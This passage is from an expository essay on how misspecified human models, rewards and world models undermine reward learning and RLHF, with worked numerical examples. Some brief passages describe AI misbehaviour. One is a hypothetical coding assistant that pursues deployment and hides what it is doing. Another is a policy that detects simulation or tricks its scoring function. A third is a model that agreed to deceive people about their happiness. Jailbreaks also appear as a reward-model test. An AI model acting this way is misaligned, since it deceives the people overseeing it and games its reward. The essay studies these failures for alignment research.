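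Suppose a model meets the chosen standard when it is correct. Skalse and Abate show that, under either standard, it tolerates a person's departure from it only if the person still behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function.

### Three models of behaviour

They applied the test to optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, the three models that most IRL algorithms use. Maximum causal entropy assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for acting unpredictably.

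| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong α |

The optimality model tolerates no error, because it uses the exact set of actions that a person is willing to take in each situation, and any change in that set leads to a different conclusion about which policies are optimal. The Boltzmann model tolerates some mistakes. If someone takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random, a Boltzmann learner will misjudge how much worse the other actions are, but it will still identify the best action in every situation. An error in β, the reliability parameter, does even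 less harm. If the true β is twice the assumed value, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, which doesn't change how policies rank.

This is close to Rohin Shah's partial defence of the Boltzmann model, that it mainly has to rank better actions higher. But the theorem holds only if people take the best action more often than any other. It doesn't apply to the smoker who wants to quit, because he smokes every day.

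### A slightly wrong discount

Most models of behaviour include a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps away worth γᵗ of its immediate value. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 8 in three steps, since 8 × 0.5³ = 1. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the later reward is worth only 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37.

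As long as nothing changes, the observer's mistake is invisible, because the observer also predicts indifference. Suppose an assistant that relies on this estimate can deliver either the later reward immediately or something worth 2. The person would much rather have the later reward, which is worth 8, but the assistant will choose the option worth 2.

In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, even one much smaller than the gap between 0.5 and 0.9, makes the standard models fail both of their standards, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. But those standards are all-or-nothing, and Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly right discount factor would give a nearly right ranking.

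Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the all-or-nothing standards with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove whatever doesn't affect how each reward function ranks policies, rescale both functions to the same size, and measure how far apart they are. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small distance limits how much someone can lose by optimising one reward function in place of the other.

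By this measure, their earlier presumption fails in the worst case. However small the error in the discount factor a learner assumes, the reward function it learns can be further from the true one than any given distance below 0.5.

An invented version of their example shows why. A walker can go straight home or stop at a friend's house on the way. The stop is worth 1 to her and nothing else matters. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer will accept any reward function under which stopping comes out ahead by 1. One that qualifies gives her 179 for arriving at the friend's house and −200 for leaving it, because

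179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1.

At her real discount factor, the total is 179 − 0.9 × 200 = −1, so going straight home is better than stopping under this reward function. Halving the gap between the discount factors would only double the numbers needed to get this result.

Few learners would choose such a strange reward function over the simple one. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, the result is a worst case. A single bad pair of reward functions breaks the guarantee. Prior knowledge can rule out such pairs. For example, if the true reward attaches to only one event, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, and the problem disappears. But the designer then has to be sure that the true reward is of this type.

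The theorem also compares the two reward functions under a single discount factor. If a Boltzmann learner uses a discount factor of 0.89 both to infer the rewards and to plan in the same environment, its errors cancel and it recommends stopping at the friend's house. The errors do damage when the environment changes, as with the assistant that could deliver a reward early, or when somebody corrects the discount factor but keeps the old rewards, in which case the system would send the walker straight home.

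The discount factor is hard to get right in practice. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary fairly widely. They leave open whether people who discount hyperbolically pose the same difficulty.

### A slightly wrong account of what actions do

The learner also needs a transition function, which gives the probability that each action leads to each new situation. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models also have no guarantee below 0.5 when this function is wrong, however small the error.

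Their example is a person walking on a slippery grid. A step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any landing to the right and −1 for any landing to the left. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for a step to the right, −1 for a step to the left and 0 for a step up or down, so both produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first favours walking right and the second left.

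A smaller error can do the same kind of damage if the stakes are higher. A bet that wins 100 on heads and loses 100 on tails should break even, on average, if the coin is fair. If heads comes up only 49 per cent of the time, the bet loses 2 on average. Large rewards and penalties that cancel under the assumed probabilities no longer cancel under the real ones, just as the 179 and the −200 stopped cancelling when the discount factor changed.

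### A small change in behaviour

A learner could have a model with every parameter right and still work from slightly wrong data, because it has to estimate a person's policy from a limited sample. Small errors in that estimate can matter because similar policies can come from dissimilar reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

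An error of one percentage point in how often someone is predicted to choose an option can reverse the inferred preference if they are nearly indifferent. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who values tea 0.02 more than coffee chooses tea 50.5 per cent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5 per cent of the time. Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, since adding 100 to the value of both drinks makes the rewards large without strengthening the preference.

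Someone who chooses almost at random may barely prefer tea, and so lose little by getting coffee, or may care a good deal but make many mistakes. The learner cannot tell these two people apart from their choices alone, so a small modelling error may not be harmless. The error is less worrying when preferences are clear. If the value of tea exceeds that of coffee by 2, the person chooses tea 88 per cent of the time, and the data would have to be off by 38 percentage points to reverse the conclusion.

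### When a better model does give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study a learner that fits reward parameters by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in its model of people by the KL divergence between a person's real choices and the predicted ones. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

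The first result is negative and concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and under every reward function, yet whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the assumed model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, so that those actions become the person's most likely ones under a very different reward. The changes are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence. Such a driver might strongly favour an angle of 3.172 degrees and have no liking for 3.171. They think we are unlikely to meet such a person, whose odd preferences would have to fall exactly on the actions in the data.

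To exclude these cases, they assume that both the real behaviour and the model are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as a parameter increases, the probability of an action can rise and then fall, but cannot fall and then rise again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate will never make them switch to vanilla. Let c measure how sharply the log-probability curves, θ* be the true parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. Then

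E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the person and the model under the true reward, over the situations that the person actually encounters.

With unlimited data, the inferred parameters are the ones that fit best. The true parameters fit the data worse than a perfect model would, by exactly D. No parameters can fit better than a perfect model, so the inferred parameters fit better than the true ones by at most D. Because of the curvature, if the true parameters are a distance d from the inferred ones, they must fit worse by at least cd²/2, so cd²/2 cannot exceed D.

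Suppose one option is worth 2 more than another to some person. The Boltzmann model predicts that they will choose it 88.1 per cent of the time, but they actually choose it 85 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.0042, and the learner infers a difference of 1.73, an error of 0.27. If the possible differences range from −3 to 3, c is about 0.045 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.43. If they range from −10 to 10, c drops to 0.000045 and the bound allows an error of up to 13.6, which is too large to be useful. c drops because, when people are almost certain to choose one option, even a large change in its value barely changes their behaviour.

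Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, but they report that many natural biases satisfy it. They tested the theory with simulated biases and with a bias derived from real players' data, using small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Small errors in the model of the player did not lead to large errors in the reward.

*Human irrationality* reports that assuming Boltzmann rationality for people with some other bias greatly harmed learning, both in random environments and in a driving simulation. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was significantly better than assuming none.

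### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

Among other biases, Hong and colleagues cover short-sightedness, which they represent as a wrong discount factor. They therefore prove a bound for an error that, according to Skalse and Abate, allows no guarantee.

Both results can be correct because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best. They call this assumption rather strong and make it to separate misspecification from non-identifiability. It rules out ambiguities like the one between the walker's simple reward and the strange one with 179 and −200, but the theorem about discount factors depends on them. Skalse and Abate reply that most real problems violate the assumption.

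They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because multiplying every reward by 100 moves the parameters a long way without changing any ranking, while reversing the sign of a very small reward function hardly moves them but reverses every ranking. And they complain that Hong and colleagues mostly leave log-concavity unexamined and don't establish whether it should hold under typical circumstances.

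A designer can often make the reward identifiable by allowing only a few features with unknown weights, such as time, cost and comfort. Small errors in the behavioural model may then cause only proportionately small harm. But those features may leave out something the person cares about. The encouraging theorem is therefore most useful to a designer who has already got the reward side of the model right.

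### Options the person never considered

To learn from a choice, a system has to know what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

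Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four grids containing patches of lava. The person demonstrates the best path among those they consider, and the robot interprets it using a wrong list of the paths they considered. Regret compares the robot's result with what it would have achieved using the right list, so negative regret means the error happened to help. Each row summarises 24 runs.

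| The robot's list | Had the person considered the best path? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Adds options | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Adds options | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to how good the robot's plan was. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst path on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only poor paths to choose from and picked one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives on the robot's list were shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long paths with as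 much lava as possible.

In the first two rows, the average harm and the average benefit cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. A real designer's mistakes need not be symmetrical in this way.

They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. This is sensible, but a long list can also mislead the robot. In the peanut example, the robot went wrong by adding an option. In another of their experiments, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because "goal" suggests an end. The robot also considered one path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this extra path alone caused a regret of 0.67.

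### Accurate on average, wrong where it counts

A learned reward can also be accurate on its training data and still produce bad behaviour. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any given level of average error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can stay within that level while a policy optimised for it has high regret.

Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's responses perfectly except for one type, which makes up a thousandth of the data and which it overrates by 10 points. The model's average error is only 0.01 points, but if that type now has the highest score, a system that maximises the score will give that type of response every time.

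Fluri and colleagues also proved that, for a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In this example, if every type of response makes up at least a thousandth of the data, an average error below 0.001 would keep the loss below 1 point. But if the rarest type makes up only a billionth, the average error would have to be below a billionth to give the same guarantee. Language models can produce an enormous number of responses that almost never appear in training data, so this kind of guarantee isn't achievable for them. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems even when developers use penalties to keep a policy close to its starting point.

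### A world model that is 1 per cent off

*Reframing inner alignment* (davidad, 2022), a forum essay, gives a simple argument that small errors do only small harm, at least when the model describes the world and not a person's preferences. Davidad is David Dalrymple, whose programme for guaranteed safety relies on proofs about a world model.

The essay proposes scoring a policy by everything it would do in a formal model of the world. Erik Jenner, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that an AI system might detect some difference between the model and reality, and that its policy could then behave well in the model but do terrible things when deployed. davidad replied that the danger grows only in proportion to something like the total variation distance between the model and reality. If the model is 1 per cent off, this weakness could add at most 1 per cent to the chance of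 failure, so the model doesn't have to be astronomically accurate. He didn't know whether this was exactly correct, but thought some theorem like this must be true.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that, for a fixed policy, the model's distribution over the complete histories that could follow deployment is within 1 per cent of the real one by this measure. If failure is an event in the history, its probability under the model then differs from its real probability by at most one percentage point. If the probability of failure is 0.5 per cent under the model, it is at most 1.5 per cent in reality.

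The distance has to be measured over whole histories because errors accumulate. If a model is off by 1 per cent at each step, the distance over 100 steps can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep the distance within 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the model may need to be accurate to about 0.001 per cent at each step.

A model with a 1 per cent error under one policy can also have a much larger error under another. For example, a delivery company's drivers might use an old bridge on one trip in 200. The company's model of the roads is perfect, except that it treats the bridge as safe when the bridge collapses under any van. For the drivers' usual behaviour, the total variation distance is at most 0.5 per cent. If a planner then sends every van across the bridge because it is the fastest route, the model predicts no accidents but every van is lost, so the distance for the new policy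 is 100 per cent.

Optimisation tends to favour policies that exploit such errors, as it does with reward models. The argument answers Jenner's objection if the model is accurate to within 1 per cent for every policy that the search could return, including one that looks for signs of being in a simulation. But this is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on the data collected so far. Jenner thought it was hopelessly intractable to define the environment that robustly, while davidad was unusually optimistic about learning world models that people can interpret.

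Using sets of distributions could make the requirement easier to meet, as davidad also suggested. If every distribution in a credal set gives a policy at most a 0.5 per cent chance of failure, the bound of 1.5 per cent holds as long as the real distribution is within 1 per cent of at least one of them, and the designer doesn't need to know which.

Alex Turner raised a different objection, that some policies would probably do bad things while tricking the scoring function into approving them. In davidad's view, this would be a fault in the definition of good and bad, which an accurate model of the world doesn't supply. The bound doesn't help with that definition, because it covers only events in the history. One could add a latent variable to the history, such as whether the smoker wants to smoke, and apply the bound to that too, but then no record of behaviour could show that the model was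 within 1 per cent.

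## Whether large neural networks remove the problem

Many of the wrong models discussed so far were small and written by hand, such as a straight line or a planner with one discount factor. Neural networks are far more flexible. In 1989 Halbert White, who had published work on maximum likelihood with wrong models seven years earlier, proved with Kurt Hornik and Maxwell Stinchcombe that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. With enough data as well, a designer might never have to choose the right family of models.

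For y = x² over [0, 2], the best straight line was wrong by up to 0.67. A network that joins 100 straight pieces end to end can stay within 0.0001 of the curve.

A second version of the argument relies on the system's ability to reason. A reader of Steinhardt's essay argued that learning human values is a research project in anthropology, so any system that attempts it must be capable of scientific work. If the data obviously formed a parabola, such a system would stop fitting lines and try other models until it found one that appeared to be well-specified.

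Progress in AI has partly supported this. Around 2015, Anca Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it lacked common sense. She no longer had this worry by the time she gave a talk while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) notes that Google's Gemini model can recognise that the owner probably cares about the house of cards.

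Flexibility improves predictions mainly where there are data. If the last piece of the network's curve continues past x = 2, the network predicts 35.8 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. A capable reasoner would recognise the parabola and predict the correct value. But when two hypotheses agree on everything the reasoner can observe, both will appear well-specified, and better reasoning about the same data may not tell them apart.

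### The formula between rewards and choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a network computes the reward r, but a fixed formula turns rewards into predicted choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β = 1. A larger network makes r a more flexible function of the prompt and the response. It doesn't change the formula or supply inputs that nobody recorded, such as who the rater was.

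*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information may show the other users how to afford college. Suppose everyone chooses exactly according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the two groups value an answer that mentions the grant as follows:

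| Group | Share of raters | Extra value of mentioning the grant | Choose the answer without the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | −1 | 73.1% |
| Low income | 20% | +10 | 0.005% |
| Everyone | 100% | +1.2 on average | 58.5% |

A reward model trained on the pooled choices reproduces the 58.5 per cent by giving the answer without the grant a reward 0.34 higher. A chatbot that maximises this reward will leave the grant out, although mentioning it is worth 1.2 more on average. As with the cold drinks, the model predicts the overall choices perfectly but gets the values wrong, and more data and a bigger network would give the same result. Even if the grant were worth 100 to the low-income students, the pooled choices would change by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, because those students already choose the answer that mentions it almost every time.

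### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, criteria and random mistakes. They assume the best case for a large network, in which the reward model can represent any function and is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of responses. They prove that the learned reward then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins a comparison.

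Borda count, an old voting rule, can give odd results. Suppose 55 per cent of raters value three responses, A, B and C, at 10, 5 and 4, while the other 45 per cent value them at 0, 5 and 4. A has the highest average value, and if raters always choose the response they value more, it beats both B and C by a majority. But A wins only 55 per cent of its comparisons, while B wins 45 per cent against A and all of them against C, or 72.5 per cent overall. The learned reward therefore puts B first, though it would have put A first if C had not been in the data.

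Borda count gives less weight to extreme values than an average does. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that the learned order matches the order of the average values when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. But no method can recover that order from comparisons alone in every case. Raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under Borda count.

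Their proposed repair, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of values instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A wide distribution suggests that something unrecorded influenced the raters.

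They tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion applied. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. The distributional rows below use a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values.

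| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional, scored by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one until the researchers scored each response by a value near the bottom of its distribution. The improvement therefore came from combining the wider family with this pessimistic scoring. The test covered only reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

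### How much value pooled comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from pooling. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own, in which the difference in utility is multiplied by the reliability parameter β. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

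(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with infinitely many users. The bound is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10.

The proof uses a population like the one in the grant example. Take β = 5, and suppose 19.9 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. All other users value the special response at 0 and the rest at 0.1. Every response then beats every other exactly half the time, so the comparisons contain no information about which one is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. With many responses to choose from, a method that has to guess will almost always miss the special one and get about 2.5 times less utility than it could have.

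More reliable raters make the bound worse because the frequency of a rater's mistakes reveals how much they care. With β = 1, a rater chooses the better response 73 per cent of the time when the difference in utility is 1 and 52 per cent of the time when it is 0.1. A rater who never makes mistakes would choose the better response every time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only which response they prefer.

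RLHF can do much worse than this bound. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β under the usual limit on how far the trained model may move from the original. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, almost every comparison involves a response c that the original model hardly ever gives. The fitted rewards get the comparisons with c right at the expense of the rare comparison between a and b. But the trained model can't move far enough to give c often, so it mostly gives a or b, and it favors the one with far lower average utility. The fitted rewards depend on which comparisons are in the data, just as the slope of a line fitted to a quadratic depended on the data. The construction needs comparisons that differ greatly from the original model's output. How badly RLHF can do without that mismatch is an open question.

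Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, achieves the lower bound in every setting that Gölz and colleagues study. Instead of fitting a reward, it seeks a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. This also lets it handle preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But the best possible guarantee is still weak, since with β = 5 it allows a loss of about 60 per cent of the achievable utility.

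A stronger guarantee requires different data. Many comparisons from the same person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. The survey lists this among several ways in which Bradley–Terry fails.

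Chatbot companies could also use what they already know about their users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a system that can respond differently to different groups of users, which may overlap. Training needs only one comparison per user, and the system approaches the same bound for every group at once. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the system is allowed to give, that group's distortion approaches 1.

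Brodkey and colleagues tried this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing coffees at random. Training for the population as a whole therefore served some groups worse than no training. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, which may make the result look better than it should. They also prove that the original lower bound applies again if the known facts about users are unrelated to their preferences.

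### When the chatbot can't express the reward

In the work on hidden context and distortion, the network can represent any reward or policy, and the trouble comes from the raters. The reverse can also happen. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats

λ log(π(y) / π₀(y))

as the reward of response y, where π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is the original and λ controls how far training may move it. It then fits this reward to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The method matches full RLHF if the chatbot can produce every possible distribution of responses, which no real network can.

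In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a single true reward and that comparisons are unlimited. Under these assumptions, if the chatbot can't express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward the chatbot can express, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the data. This is White's result about misspecified models, applied to rewards instead of distributions.

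In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The chatbot has one parameter θ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can't make the first more likely without making the second less likely. The table shows the outcome for λ = 2.

| Nearly all comparisons are between | First response (reward 2) | Second response (reward 3) | Third response (reward 1) | Average reward |
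|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| First and third | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| First and second | 25% | 42% | 33% | 2.09 |

In the second row, raters correctly prefer the first response to the third. DPO makes the first response more likely, but this also makes the best response less likely, so the chatbot ends up worse than before training. Full RLHF with an accurate reward model would have moved θ in the opposite direction.

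Their fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the chatbot can't express, and a penalty steers them towards adjustments that wouldn't affect the outcome of full RLHF. The theory covers only small changes to the original model. In one test, Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. It answered 25.4 per cent correctly before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO.

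Larger networks should reduce this kind of misspecification because they can express more reward functions. The experiments give only weak evidence of this. AuxDPO's advantage was smallest for the largest of the three models in three of four comparisons, but in two of those three it was nearly as small for the second-largest model.

### Wider formulas and worst-case raters

Some researchers replace the Bradley–Terry formula with a wider family of models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the reward of a response as a random quantity and derives Bradley–Terry as a special case. A wider family still can't recover how strongly people feel if their choices don't contain that information.

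Another approach, distributionally robust training, keeps the formula and prepares for a change in the raters. It considers every distribution of preferences within a chosen distance of the training data and minimises the loss under the worst of them, which is the maximin rule again. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) allows separately for changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts and in the preferences within a group. Earlier methods dealt with one of these or treated them all together. In the paper's reported results, TPO does as well as or better than standard and robust versions of DPO. The bound on the error in its fitted parameters shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data from that group.

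In the grant example, suppose the designer allows each group's share to change by up to 10 percentage points. The worst case is then 70 per cent high-income and 30 per cent low-income raters, and the reward advantage of leaving the grant out falls from 0.34 to 0.05. If the designer allows larger changes, the advantage falls to zero and stays there, because at that point the model predicts both groups' choices equally badly. Robust training can therefore stop the reward model from favouring the majority's choice, but it doesn't make the model favour mentioning the grant, which is better on average.

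*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to the learned reward, which it treats as a proxy for what the user population wants. It corrects this reward for a range of possible average rewards, without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. An earlier robust method, in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), kept its performance in three sets of tests when preferences shifted, but its guarantees assume that the training data cover the relevant responses well enough.

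The designer must still decide which changes to allow for. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that caution can lower average utility and that preference labels can be systematically wrong. Changing the mix of raters won't correct a mistake they all share.

### Correct feedback and the wrong lesson

A network can also go wrong even when it can represent the true function and all its feedback is correct. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a problem they called underspecification, in which many parameter settings of a model do equally well on test data that resembles the training data but behave differently on other data.

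One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so daily rates of 0.3 and 0.1 produce the same early growth as rates of 0.4 and 0.2. But at the peak, 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. One of these pairs of rates may be exactly right, but the early data can't show which.

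D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in large networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones. Networks for detecting eye disease also varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

Later work was more encouraging. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on data from new sources too. There were exceptions, including tissue scans from a new hospital, so a developer can't assume the pattern will hold in a new field.

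The same problem can lead an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had always been for reaching the coin, but in training, seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level had led to the same behaviour.

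In 2022 Rohin Shah and other researchers at DeepMind collected further cases. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties. They also prompted a language model with examples in which it asked for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question.

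More varied training can expose the difference between two goals, but ordinary training may neglect the rare cases that reveal it. In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent trained to maximise average reward can misgeneralise in this way even when it comes close to the maximum, while an agent that comes close to minimising its largest expected regret can't. In simple grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theorem describes. Here, planning for the worst case helps an agent learn which goal its designers meant.

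### What the model knows and what it is trained to do

Scale reduces the misspecification that arises when a network can't represent a predictive relation. With more data of the right kind, it also reduces errors in predicting choices, and in Gao's experiments larger reward models withstood more optimisation. But scale doesn't correct a wrong formula linking values to choices or identify raters whom nobody recorded. It also doesn't separate what people want from their mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be done from behaviour alone.

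A more capable model may learn what people want from training data other than human feedback, such as text in which people discuss their regrets and explain their reasons. Dragan thinks models increasingly have this knowledge, but developers don't know how to extract it and make it the training target, so they train on human feedback instead. In her example, a coding assistant gets good feedback when engineers deploy its changes, so it may learn to get changes deployed whether or not people want them. It might predict that people would object and still pursue deployment, which would give it a reason to hide what it was doing.

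She considers asking the model directly a promising alternative. In 2024, however, when she asked for only a yes or no, one model agreed to make people falsely believe they were happy. It refused when she also asked it to explain its answer. Newer models may be more consistent, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

Dragan also recommends keeping a distribution over possible rewards instead of settling on one. This would help with accidental correlations in the feedback, such as raters seeming to like emojis, but not with feedback that is systematically biased. She thinks mistakes in learned rewards have done limited harm so far partly because models haven't been good at pursuing goals in new situations. As models get better at this, the errors that scaling doesn't fix will do more damage.

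## Whether a system can notice and repair a wrong model

A wrong model does less harm if its errors show up early enough for someone to correct them. Errors seem easy to spot when a model only makes predictions, because anyone can compare the predictions with what happens. But an agent that acts also chooses which data it gets, so it can end up with data that agree with its wrong model.

### Data that confirm a wrong model

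*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a tax example, simplified here. A worker can earn 1 or 2, and earning 2 takes extra effort equivalent to losing 0.4. The tax rate is 25 per cent on an income of 1 and 50 per cent on an income of 2. After tax and effort, she is left with 0.75 if she earns 1 and 0.6 if she earns 2, so she should earn 1. But she believes that the rate is the same at every income. While she earns 2, every bill shows a rate of 50 per cent, just as her model predicts. She calculates that earning 1 would leave her with 0.5, so she keeps earning 2.

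Experimenting wouldn't change her mind. If she earned 1 for a while, she would see a rate of 25 per cent, conclude that earning 2 would leave her with 1.1, and go back to earning 2. Averaging the two rates wouldn't help either, because she prefers to earn 2 at any flat rate below 60 per cent.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the general case. An agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if its behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the parameters θ that minimise

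K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) · D(Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x)),

where σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q gives the true probabilities of the consequences, and Q_θ gives the probabilities under the model. This is the Kullback-Leibler limit for a misspecified learner, weighted by the agent's own behaviour. An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so the model can be wrong about it by any amount. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the agent's beliefs are correct.

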